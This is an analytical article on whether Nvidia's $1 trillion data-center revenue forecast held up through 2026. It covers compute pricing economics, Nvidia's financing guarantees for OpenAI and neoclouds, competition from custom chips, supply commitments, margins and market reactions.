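Richard Windsor, an independent analyst who writes the *Radio Free Mobile* newsletter, questioned in March whether data center operators could keep earning more from expensive Nvidia hardware. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of his argument, Blackwell was supposed to improve the economics of running AI, but fierce competition pushed down the price of computing and revenue stagnated.

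In a hypothetical example, a data center sells 100 units of computing a day at $1 each and earns $100. The owner then replaces the chips with new ones that produce three times as much computing from the same electricity. If the price stays at $1, the data center earns $300 a day, which easily justifies expensive chips.

But its competitors buy the same chips, so they also have three times as much to sell, and they cut prices to keep their machines busy. Once the price falls to 33 cents, 300 units bring in about $100 again. The owner has paid for new chips but has the same revenue as before, and the people who use AI get all the benefit.

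Nvidia's own figures for Rubin show how much depends on the price. Nvidia said in August that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell, and that its revenue per gigawatt of data center rises from $25 billion to $40 billion. If the price of computing fell by 97%, an operator that upgraded would earn about the same as before while paying Nvidia 60% more. If the price fell by 95%, its revenue would rise by half. Nobody can forecast prices that precisely. (The thirtyfold gain is also Nvidia's own comparison and probably a favorable one.)

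The weakest step in the argument is the assumption about demand. The price in the example falls to 33 cents only if that's what it takes to sell 300 units. If customers want 300 units at 60 cents, the data center earns $180. Cheaper computing raises revenue whenever the amount people buy grows by a larger factor than the price falls. AI agents could easily increase demand that much, because they use far more computing than a person typing questions.

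Even if Windsor is right about the operators, Nvidia's sales might not fall for quite a while. An operator that refuses to upgrade still has only 100 units to sell, now at 33 cents each, and earns $33. That is worse than upgrading, even though upgrading is a bad deal too. Competition would therefore keep all the operators buying until one ran out of cash or was no longer willing to spend it, which is one reason to watch the hyperscalers' free cash flow as well as their orders.

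### "Compute is revenues"

Huang argued that customers who lack computing power lose sales. "In this new world of AI, compute is revenues," he told analysts in February, according to Gerut. Cloud companies charge for tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and generate, and they need chips to produce them. Asked whether customers could keep up their spending, Huang said he was confident their cash flow would grow.

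Cloud revenue in 2026 mostly supports Huang. Chittum reported that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Whatever happened to revenue with the early Blackwell systems, this isn't stagnation. (Google also runs its cloud on chips of its own design, so Nvidia can't take credit for all of it.)

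Whether the revenue justifies the cost is harder to judge. Azure's 48% growth looks poor beside an 84% rise in the four companies' capital spending, but much of that spending pays for sites that have not opened yet. Profits, meanwhile, look flattering because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Google spent up to $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter and expects such equipment to last six years, so it will deduct only about $5.6 billion a year from its profits.

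Huang's confidence in customers' cash flow was partly right. Their free cash flow fell by $147 billion in the year to September, but their capital spending rose by at least $170 billion over the same period, assuming it never fell from one quarter to the next. Cash from their operations therefore probably grew, but by less than capital spending.

Pressure from their own investors could lead hyperscalers to cut spending well before they run out of customers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, about $500 billion, in a day after its October results. Its cloud revenue had doubled, but its earnings missed estimates and growth in its search business had slowed. Amazon fell by roughly 7% after its own results, while Microsoft, which beat estimates, rose by about 4%.

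Meta has less to show for its spending so far. It told investors that Muse, its AI model, takes a lot of computing to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make the model profitable once revenue is large enough.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic matter even more to the argument because they rent so much of the cloud companies' capacity. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show* that OpenAI alone projected spending $665 billion on cloud servers through 2030, although it may not have signed contracts for all of that spending. The projection is about a third of the $2 trillion backlog of orders that Kress cited in August as a sign of the cloud industry's health.

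Huang said in August that the labs' sales were "skyrocketing" and their margins fantastic, but gave no figures. Kress said that nearly 20 AI startups each had revenue running above $1 billion a year, up from 13 at the end of 2025. She also said that investors had put more than $400 billion of venture capital into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that the companies spend roughly 70% of such money on computing. At that rate, about $280 billion would go to computing. This is far more than Nvidia's entire data center revenue in those six months, though the startups will spend it over a longer period and not all of it on Nvidia's chips. A large part of the demand for computing is therefore funded by investors rather than by people paying to use AI, and that part will last only as long as investors stay enthusiastic.

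### How money can go in a circle

Some of those investors' money comes from Nvidia. Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia funds a customer that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spent all of it on Nvidia systems, those systems would cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make at its gross margin of 75%.

| Step | Nvidia's cash | Nvidia's revenue |
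|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys a stake in the lab | −$10 billion | – |
| Nvidia pays to have the systems made | −$2.5 billion | – |
| The lab buys the systems | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Total | −$2.5 billion | +$10 billion |

Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but it has less cash than when it started. It has in effect exchanged systems that cost it $2.5 billion for part of the lab. That is an excellent investment if the lab does well, but if the lab fails, Nvidia has in effect given the systems away.

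Nvidia could lose more in market value than in cash. Investors who treat the $7.5 billion as ordinary yearly profit and pay 20 times earnings will value it at $150 billion, ignoring taxes and other costs. If the sales stop when Nvidia stops investing, that $150 billion disappears too.

A guarantee has a similar effect, but Nvidia pays nothing at first. A lab wants to lease a data center, but lenders won't finance construction because they doubt that the lab can pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia promises to cover up to $10 billion of losses if the lab defaults. The lenders then agree to finance the data center, the developer builds it, and someone fills it with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has to pay only if the lab defaults, most likely at a time when other customers have also stopped buying.

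The sales can still reflect real demand, depending on how much money enters the circle from outside. The lab may have had other investors ready to pay for the same chips, and its users may pay it enough to buy the next batch.

### From a letter of intent to a $105 billion guarantee

Nvidia changed its plans for supporting OpenAI several times. Under a September 2025 letter of intent between the companies, Nvidia was to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's infrastructure. By February 2026 Huang was calling this "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In July, Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) described reports of a much larger plan, with a $250 billion guarantee for a campus in Ohio and another $350 billion to finance chips.

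The final guarantee was less than half that size. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus, which SB Energy is developing and where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. According to Kress's written commentary, quoted by Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, the guarantee covers land, power and the buildings, takes effect in phases and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, adds that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers, not the rent.

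Nvidia expects each generation of chips installed in Ohio to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. It expects the first buildings there to be ready only in fiscal 2029, roughly calendar 2028. Little of that revenue can therefore count toward the $1 trillion forecast, which ends in 2027, and Nvidia didn't need the Ohio deal to reach that total.

With another $3.5 billion for the leases of AI cloud companies, Nvidia's guarantees came to a maximum of $108.5 billion. Kress disclosed several other kinds of support on the August call:

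- Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. All its stakes in private companies and infrastructure financiers came to $99 billion by late July, up from $22.3 billion in January, according to Hudson Labs.
- For a second, unnamed lab, Nvidia would lend its credit to nearly 2 gigawatts of computing.
- Six financial firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, planned to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia noted in its results that this was still subject to definitive agreements.
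- Some large customers with good credit had received more time to pay, and the average wait for payment had risen to 60 days.

Nvidia also began making deals with neoclouds in which it promises to pay for part of a data center's capacity if nobody else rents it. Suppose a site could earn $100 million a year and Nvidia promises to cover $40 million, which lenders can then count on. Nvidia has already earned money by selling the chips, and it also receives a share of the other $60 million if the neocloud rents out everything, but it must pay the full $40 million a year if the neocloud rents out nothing.

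Kress said roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year would come from labs for which it expected to use its balance sheet. That share excludes labs that can pay their own way, so it measures sales that depend partly on Nvidia's help. At the 70% growth Nvidia was then forecasting for fiscal 2028, a quarter would be about $175 billion. If Nvidia lost those sales and nobody else bought the chips, revenue would grow by about 27% instead.

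Other customers would probably take many of the chips the labs didn't buy. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue, more than Nvidia could supply chips for. Subtracting the labs' $175 billion from doubled demand would still leave growth of nearly 60%. But this calculation assumes that the labs' problems wouldn't affect other customers. A lab that couldn't pay Nvidia couldn't pay its cloud providers either, so they would want fewer chips too.

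### How markets responded

The July reports of a $250 billion guarantee worried lenders and shareholders. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) cites Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, who wrote that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose from 40 basis points to 82. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000.

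That is a big change from a very low level. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, 82 basis points implies about a 1.4% chance of default a year, up from 0.7%. The true odds are probably lower, because the price of the insurance also includes compensation to the seller for taking the risk. Lenders thought Nvidia had become somewhat riskier by putting its credit behind other companies, but they didn't think it was about to fail.

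Birmingham also wrote that Nvidia's shares lost $250 billion of value, about 5% of the company. That equals the whole reported guarantee, but the guarantee alone would justify such a loss only if Nvidia were certain to pay all of it and get nothing back. Shareholders must have been worried about something else as well, or about other news entirely. Birmingham thought investors took the smaller final figure of $105 billion to mean "less demand and not less risk". If the customers with the most ambitious plans can't pay for them without Nvidia's guarantee, then demand from customers who can pay is smaller than it looked.

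### Kress's defense

Kress raised the criticism herself in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She argued mainly that the labs have plenty of paying customers but too little computing power, and that they are growing faster than their access to credit. A young company with fast-growing sales can struggle to sign a 20-year lease because it has no long track record, and a supplier who knows the business well may be right to vouch for it. Kress also expected the labs to become the largest technology companies in history.

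Kress also said that Nvidia's risk was limited because its chips are "fungible and durable", so another customer can use them if one drops out. This argument holds up well if a single lab fails while chips are scarce, but much less well if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, because no other customer would be waiting. The Ohio guarantee also covers land, power and buildings, which Nvidia can't move.

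She said of the neocloud deals, "Independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits. We're not making loans." It's true that Nvidia isn't making loans, but a moment earlier she had explained that lenders typically require a long-term guarantee and that Nvidia's promise gives them the confidence to finance the project. That is hard to reconcile with her claim about merits, because deals that could get financing on their own merits wouldn't need the promise.

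Her strongest argument is that the nearly $50 billion in the labs was a small fraction of the free cash flow Nvidia expected over the same period. Vivek Arya of Bank of America added up all the commitments in the August filing and got about $500 billion over several years, but $279 billion of that was for supplies and production capacity, which Nvidia needs to build its products. Those commitments would also hurt Nvidia in a downturn, but they don't prop up its customers.

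### Autumn 2026

Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell 15% to 20% in a week in October, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A yield that high means lenders see a serious risk of default, and a company that has to borrow at 15% will struggle to profit from the chips it buys. Huang said at the time that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*, and Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares.

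The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds. Parekh breaks the total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments as of the July quarter and more than $7 billion of direct investments. The headline overstates the neoclouds' share, because the commitments presumably include the $105 billion for the Ohio campus, which is for OpenAI. If so, they overlap with the $108.5 billion that Nvidia disclosed in August, and adding the two totals would count some commitments twice.

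By November the most Nvidia could have to pay under its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio campus still accounted for $105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October. This was to be expected because most of the support was not yet in effect.

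Nvidia could afford even the maximum of $118 billion. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so that is less than two quarters' profit, and any payments would be spread over years. The payments would be much harder to afford if the defaults came in a slump that also cut Nvidia's profits.

The hyperscalers showed no sign of such a slump. They put their first Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). By early December 2026, the strain was showing in the neoclouds' borrowing costs and the hyperscalers' free cash flow, but not yet in Nvidia's sales.

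## Could rivals and rising costs cut into Nvidia's growth?

Even if customers keep spending, they could buy more of their chips elsewhere, and Nvidia could earn less on each chip it sells. By November 2026 there were signs of both. Nvidia's share of the largest cloud companies' spending seemed to be shrinking slightly, and it expected its profit margin to fall by about three percentage points. But its sales were growing so fast that its profits were still rising.

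### Why inference worried investors

Training creates an AI model, and inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Nvidia dominated training, but Reuters reported on the day of the keynote that the company's graphics processors faced more competition in inference. Inference was also growing quickly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had spent heavily on training, turned to serving hundreds of millions of users.

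Rivals can compete more easily in inference than in training because the work changes less. Researchers who train models keep trying new methods and need chips that can handle all of them. A finished model repeats much the same calculations for every user, so a company can design a chip that does those well and little else. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design such chips. Companies can also run some models on CPUs, which Bloomberg says are generally cheaper than AI accelerators, usually need less power and can do other work.

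Custom chips take years to design, though, and inference can change in the meantime. Kindig gives the example of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering and so need much more computing per answer. GPUs can adapt to such a change through new software, while a company with a specialized chip may have to wait for its next design.

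Nvidia doesn't report revenue from training and inference separately, so investors can't directly check how it is doing in inference (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

### The Groq-based chips and the CPUs

At GTC, Nvidia responded by offering more kinds of chip. It had licensed Groq's technology for $17 billion, according to Reuters, and planned to split the work of answering each request between two chips. A Rubin GPU handles "prefill", in which the model takes in the user's request, and a Groq-based chip then handles "decode", in which the model writes the answer one token at a time. Decoding depends more on how fast a chip can move data than on how fast it can calculate, and the Groq-based chips have fast memory built in.

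Nvidia said the combination would raise the speed from about 100 tokens a second to 1,500 or more. Few people would notice, because 100 tokens a second is already faster than anyone reads. But an AI agent that needs 30,000 tokens from another agent would wait 20 seconds instead of five minutes.

Kindig thought the Groq-based racks were more important news than the $1 trillion forecast. Other analysts doubted that enough customers would pay for the extra speed. They noted that Nvidia's highest estimates of what its customers could earn depended on "ultra-premium" prices of up to $150 per million tokens, nearly ten times the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that price, one agent producing 1,500 tokens a second would cost $810 an hour. Some work is worth that much, but probably not enough to fill a quarter of a data center, the share Huang suggested in March. The doubters look right so far, since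 Huang was calling the chips a niche product by May.

The standalone CPUs have done better. In March Huang called them a "multi-billion-dollar business", and Nvidia had already agreed to supply Meta. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the neocloud CoreWeave were also using Vera CPUs by November. On that month's earnings call, Kress said that AI agents had created far more demand for CPUs than suppliers could meet, and that Nvidia's total CPU revenue should more than double in fiscal 2028, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. Agents need CPUs because they spend much of their time on ordinary software tasks, such as searching files or testing code.

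Nvidia also found a way to earn money from custom chips. Its NVLink Fusion program lets other companies' chips connect to Nvidia's racks, and in the autumn Nvidia expanded its work on the program with the chip designer MediaTek. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips may still buy Nvidia's networking.

### How Nvidia can lose share and still grow

The research firm TrendForce estimated that custom chips accounted for 20.9% of AI server shipments in 2025 and forecast 27.8% for 2026, according to Kindig. The remaining share, which is mostly Nvidia's but includes AMD's, would therefore fall from 79.1% to 72.2%.

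Suppose companies shipped 100 AI servers in 2025. The table applies TrendForce's shares to different rates of market growth in 2026.

| Market growth | Custom-chip servers | Change | Other servers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.8 | +33% | 72.2 | −9% |
| 10% | 30.6 | +46% | 79.4 | about 0% |
| 50% | 41.7 | +100% | 108.3 | +37% |
| 100% | 55.6 | +166% | 144.4 | +83% |

Nvidia and AMD together ship more servers than the year before as long as the market grows by more than 9.6%, even though custom chips have gained seven points of market share.

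TrendForce counts servers rather than their dollar value, which makes custom chips look more important to Nvidia's revenue than they are. Kindig contrasts systems that cost $40,000 with ones that cost $15,000. If all of Nvidia's and AMD's systems cost the higher amount and all custom systems cost the lower, a custom share of 27.8% by number would be less than 13% by value.

A cloud company might still choose the $40,000 system because electricity is scarce. Suppose it has a site with a fixed supply of power. Filling the site with custom chips would cost $1.5 billion and earn the company $1 billion a year, leaving $2.5 billion after four years, ignoring other costs. Nvidia's equipment would cost $4 billion. If it produced twice as much computing from the same power, the company would earn $8 billion over the four years and have $4 billion left. If it produced only one and a half times as much,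 the company would have $2 billion left and would do better with its own chips. Nvidia can therefore charge much more than its rivals only while it stays well ahead in computing per watt.

### Did rivals take sales from Nvidia in 2026?

Nvidia's sales to the hyperscalers are the best evidence, since several of them design their own chips. Those sales were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October, 23% more than in the previous quarter. Revenue from other data center customers, such as neoclouds and AI labs, rose 195% from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing.

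Those figures imply that hyperscale revenue was about $35 billion a year earlier and had grown by 71%. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta grew 84% over almost the same period. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue therefore fell from about 31% of the four companies' spending to about 29%. (These percentages are rough, because Nvidia's hyperscale customers include other companies.)

This fits the idea that custom chips are gaining share among the companies that make them, while Nvidia grows fastest among customers that mostly have no chips of their own. There are other explanations too. The hyperscalers may have spent more on land and buildings that they will fill with chips later, and Nvidia's financial support for neoclouds and labs helped its other sales. Either way, the hyperscalers bought far more from Nvidia than a year earlier, so any sales lost to custom chips slowed Nvidia's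 growth rather than reducing its sales to them.

AMD's forecasts also suggest that rivals are growing alongside Nvidia. AMD planned to release its MI400 AI chips, sold in racks called Helios, in the second half of 2026. In August, AMD expected its server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November, according to Kindig's research firm, it expected that revenue to more than double and its AI chip revenue to "significantly more than double". *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Nvidia raised its own growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% that same month.

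Both forecasts can come true. Suppose Nvidia had 80% of the AI chip market, close to Goldberg's figure from March, and its sales grew by 75% in a year while its rivals' combined sales grew by 150%. The market would grow by 90%, and Nvidia's share would fall to about 74%. AMD's AI chip business is much smaller than Nvidia's, so it can double without making much difference to Nvidia.

Broadcom competes with Nvidia by helping other companies design custom chips and by selling networking equipment. Nvidia has been gaining in networking, where its revenue grew 263% in the quarter it reported in February. Its management said it had overtaken Broadcom as the world's largest Ethernet company.

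None of this shows what customers would choose if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Nvidia was short of supply, so some customers may have bought AMD's chips as well. AMD could then grow without Nvidia losing a sale. Once supply catches up, the two companies will compete more directly for orders.

Rental prices also suggest that Nvidia's chips were scarce. Kress said in November that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which are two generations old, at up to twice the original price. The rental price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Kress presumably picked favorable examples, but rents for old chips would hardly rise if customers could easily switch to something cheaper.

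### Four times the supply commitments

To sell more chips, Nvidia needs memory, factory space and packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit. The amount it has promised to pay suppliers for these has grown rapidly.

| End of | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

Kress attributed the jump over the summer to rising memory costs. Most of the $279 billion was for long-term contracts with the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026). Part of the increase therefore reflects higher memory prices, so the increase doesn't mean that Nvidia expects to sell proportionally more chips.

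Nvidia is also paying for new capacity. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that the company announced deals with six suppliers in October and was reserving capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage of production. In November Nvidia added agreements with companies including Foxconn, which assembles its systems, and Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). Kress said some supply agreements run to the end of the decade, Kerravala reported.

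Supply commitments of $390 billion are large even for Nvidia. Its margin forecast for fiscal 2028 implies that it will spend $27.50 on production for every $100 of sales. At that rate, the supplies would be enough for about $1.4 trillion of sales, so Nvidia evidently expects very high sales to continue for several years.

If those sales don't come, Nvidia will still owe its suppliers much of the money. The $390 billion is about six times Nvidia's profit in the quarter to October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers.

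The contracts also give Nvidia an advantage over rivals, who need memory too. John Belton of the investment firm Gabelli Funds told Gerut that Nvidia had probably got ahead of the price increases by agreeing early to long-term deals at fixed prices. That helps as long as memory stays expensive, but if prices collapsed, Nvidia could end up paying more than competitors who had waited.

### What a three-point fall in margin costs

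Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the products. In November 2025 Kress said that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep the margin "in the mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

A year later Nvidia was still managing this. Its margin, excluding some one-off items, was 75.0% in the quarter to July and 74.9% in the quarter to October, above its forecast of 74%. But it expects 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, which Kress called the low point, and 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028.

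On $100 billion of sales, a drop in gross margin from 75% to 72% would cut gross profit by 4%, from $75 billion to $72 billion. If research, salaries and other operating expenses are $9 billion, operating profit would fall by 4.5%, from $66 billion to $63 billion. Nvidia would need about $104 billion of sales at the lower margin to earn the original $75 billion of gross profit.

Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January shows the effect. The company expects revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the previous quarter. At a margin of 71.5%, gross profit would be about $93 billion, only 7% more. The quarter also has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so gross profit per week would be about $6.6 billion, practically the same as in the previous quarter. Nvidia will probably do better than this, because it usually beats its forecasts, but higher costs could cancel out nearly all the benefit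 of higher sales for one quarter.

Rising costs matter much less over the following year. If the gross margin averages about 74% in fiscal 2027 and 72.5% in fiscal 2028, revenue growth of 75% would produce gross profit growth of about 71%. Lowering the revenue growth forecast by a few percentage points would reduce gross profit growth as much as the whole decline in margin does.

### Can Nvidia pass the costs on?

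A lower margin doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia earns less on each system. The table uses a product that originally sells for $100 and costs $25 to make.

| | Price | Cost | Profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $25 | $75 | 75% |
| Nvidia absorbs a $3 cost increase | $100 | $28 | $72 | 72% |
| Nvidia passes on a $5 cost increase | $105 | $30 | $75 | 71.4% |
| Price rises 15%, margin settles at 72.5% | $115 | $32 | $83 | 72.5% |

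In the third row, Nvidia passes on all the extra cost and earns the same $75 as before, but its margin falls by more than three points because the price is higher.

The last row uses an estimate from Birmingham of Rex Financial. According to Gerut, Birmingham wrote in August that Nvidia was raising prices by about 15% to cover memory costs. If the estimate is right and the margin settles where Kress expects, Nvidia will earn more on each system than it did before memory became expensive. Birmingham thought the increases were risky because nobody yet knew what return customers would earn on their AI spending.

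Higher prices also make custom chips more attractive. In the earlier example of a site with limited power, Nvidia's equipment cost $4 billion and had to produce at least 1.6 times as much computing as custom chips to be worth buying. If its price rose by 15% and the price of custom chips stayed the same, it would have to produce almost 1.8 times as much. But custom chips also use expensive memory, so their costs are rising too. Kress said in November that she was confident in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out changing it in response to competition.

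## Has the forecast held up, and did investors come round?

Nvidia is well ahead of the pace the $1 trillion forecast required. By 25 October 2026 it had reported about $466 billion of data center revenue since the start of fiscal 2026, and it could reach $1 trillion by January 2028 without growing further. Investors came round for a while. In early October the shares were 29% higher than on the day of the keynote, but by 4 December they were about 24% below that level.

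### Three quarters of results

Nvidia has reported results three times since the keynote. It beat its own revenue guidance each time, by a growing margin.

| Quarter | Guidance | Average estimate | Revenue | Above guidance | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | $78.0 billion | $78.5 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6% | −0.9% after hours |
| May to July | $91.0 billion | $92.2 billion | $96.2 billion | 5.7% | over +4% after hours |
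| August to October | $108.0 billion | $105.4 billion (in August) | $115.8 billion | 7.2% | −23% over the week |

The $105.4 billion estimate in *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) predates Nvidia's guidance of $108 billion, so analysts presumably raised it later. Earnings give a fairer comparison. *Nvidia Could Become the World's First $10 Trillion Company on This Date* (Jadeja, 2026) reports that in early October analysts expected $2.47 a share for the quarter. Nvidia's adjusted earnings were $2.68 a share.

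Investors hardly reacted to the May results. The shares closed at $223.47 before the report and slipped to $221.38 afterwards, according to *Nvidia (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Transcript* (2026), a copy posted on an investing blog. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $75.2 billion for the quarter, 3% more than analysts expected. But the shares had already risen 22% since the keynote, and investors were used to Nvidia beating estimates by a few percent.

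In the quarter to October, data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93% of revenue, as reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nearly $20 billion of that came from Vera Rubin in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. A delay to the new chips had been one of the obvious risks to Huang's forecast. In August, Kress had told investors to expect Rubin to make up about 20% of data center revenue in the October quarter. Rubin's share was just under 19%, but total data center revenue was higher than she had forecast.

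Sales to hyperscalers rose by about $11 billion from the previous quarter, and sales to all other customers rose by about $7 billion. Kress had expected most of the growth to come from those other customers, with hyperscalers' purchases picking up later as the supply of Rubin grew.

Nvidia reported in August that its free cash flow had fallen to $21.3 billion, from $48.6 billion in the previous quarter, even though revenue had grown by 18%. The main reason was that the amount customers owed it had risen by $22 billion in three months. The forecast concerns revenue, so the fall in cash flow doesn't count against it, but Nvidia had yet to collect a good part of the money from its record sales.

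### Did Nvidia raise the $1 trillion?

Nvidia doesn't appear to have raised the forecast. Kress repeated it in May, and Dolphin Research noted that it was unchanged. When an analyst asked Huang that month what might add to it, he said, among other things, that Nvidia was gaining a larger share of the computing behind the leading AI models, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*.

In August, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's latest guidance amounted to about $200 billion more than the $1 trillion, according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). He asked which products explained the increase, how much of it came from higher prices, and what the number would be without supply limits. Huang replied that this last number "would be a lot higher" and talked at length about customers outside the hyperscalers. He didn't confirm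 the $200 billion, say anything about prices or give a new total.

Rasgon's estimate was about right for data center revenue, which would total roughly $1.2 trillion over the three years under the August guidance. But some of the extra $200 billion would come from standalone CPUs and other products that Huang had left out in March, so not all of it is an increase in the forecast for Blackwell and Rubin.

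Huang also said on that call that Nvidia had "never forecasted or never guided to a year in advance". The March forecast looked even further ahead, so he evidently didn't regard it as guidance. That may be why Nvidia never formally updated the forecast, even after its own guidance made it look low.

### Why 70% moved the shares more than $1 trillion

On 26 August Kress said that Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. Analysts had expected it to grow by 44%, to roughly $570 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no dollar figure for the year, but Gerut calculated that 70% growth implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion.

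That was about $125 billion more than analysts expected, mostly because of the higher growth rate. Their estimates implied revenue of about $396 billion in fiscal 2027. Growth of 70% from that level, instead of 44%, would add about $103 billion to fiscal 2028 revenue. The rest of the difference comes from a higher starting point, because Nvidia's latest results and guidance pointed to fiscal 2027 revenue of around $410 billion.

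The table compares the August guidance for 2027 with what the March forecast implied for that year. The March figures are what remains of the forecast after subtracting a range of estimates for sales through 2026.

| | March forecast | August guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Implied for 2027 | $450–500 billion | about $695 billion |
| What analysts expected | $443 billion | about $570 billion |
| Difference | $7–57 billion | about $125 billion |
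| Difference in percent | 2–13% | 22% |
| Line of revenue | Blackwell and Rubin | Nvidia's total |

The $1 trillion forecast was larger, but it covered three years, one of which was already over, and analysts had most of it in their models. The 70% forecast was for a single year that hadn't started. Investors could also compare it immediately with analysts' published estimates of Nvidia's total revenue in fiscal 2028. In March they first had to work out how much of the $1 trillion belonged to 2027.

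The order of events that evening supports this explanation. Nvidia's results release gave guidance only for the next quarter. That guidance, $108 billion, was at the top of the range investors were privately hoping for, so it was no great surprise, and the shares slipped at first, according to Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026). They rose more than 4% after Kress gave the outlook for fiscal 2028. "I think the whole market was like, 'Whoa, 70%,'" Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut.

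The comparison slightly understates the March reaction. The 4% gain was measured after hours, when few people trade, while the keynote is usually judged by the gain at the close. Nvidia's shares were also up more than 4% at their peak during the keynote, though much of that gain came before Huang began to speak.

A 4% rise is still small for such a large surprise. Nvidia was keeping about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, so an extra $125 billion of sales would add about $70 billion in profit, or 1.4% of the company's $5 trillion value. If investors had also expected profits to be 22% higher in every later year, the shares should have risen by about 22%. Investors seem to have counted the extra sales in 2027 and only a small part of what might follow, or many of them may already have expected much more than 44%.

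### How firm is the guidance?

Nvidia attributed the 70% to supply limits, since customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Huang was less precise about how much supply Nvidia had secured: "we have supply for 70%, we have more supply than 70%, but about 70%".

If customers really want twice as much, their demand could fall 15% short of their forecasts and Nvidia would still sell everything it could get made. That margin of safety may be smaller than it looks, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and they can drop the extra requests once supply improves.

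Higher prices will provide some of the growth. Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. If prices rise by the 15% that Birmingham of Rex Financial estimated, 70% more revenue requires only about 48% more product. This makes the guidance easier to meet, since Nvidia needs fewer chips from its suppliers, but customers have to pay more for the same equipment.

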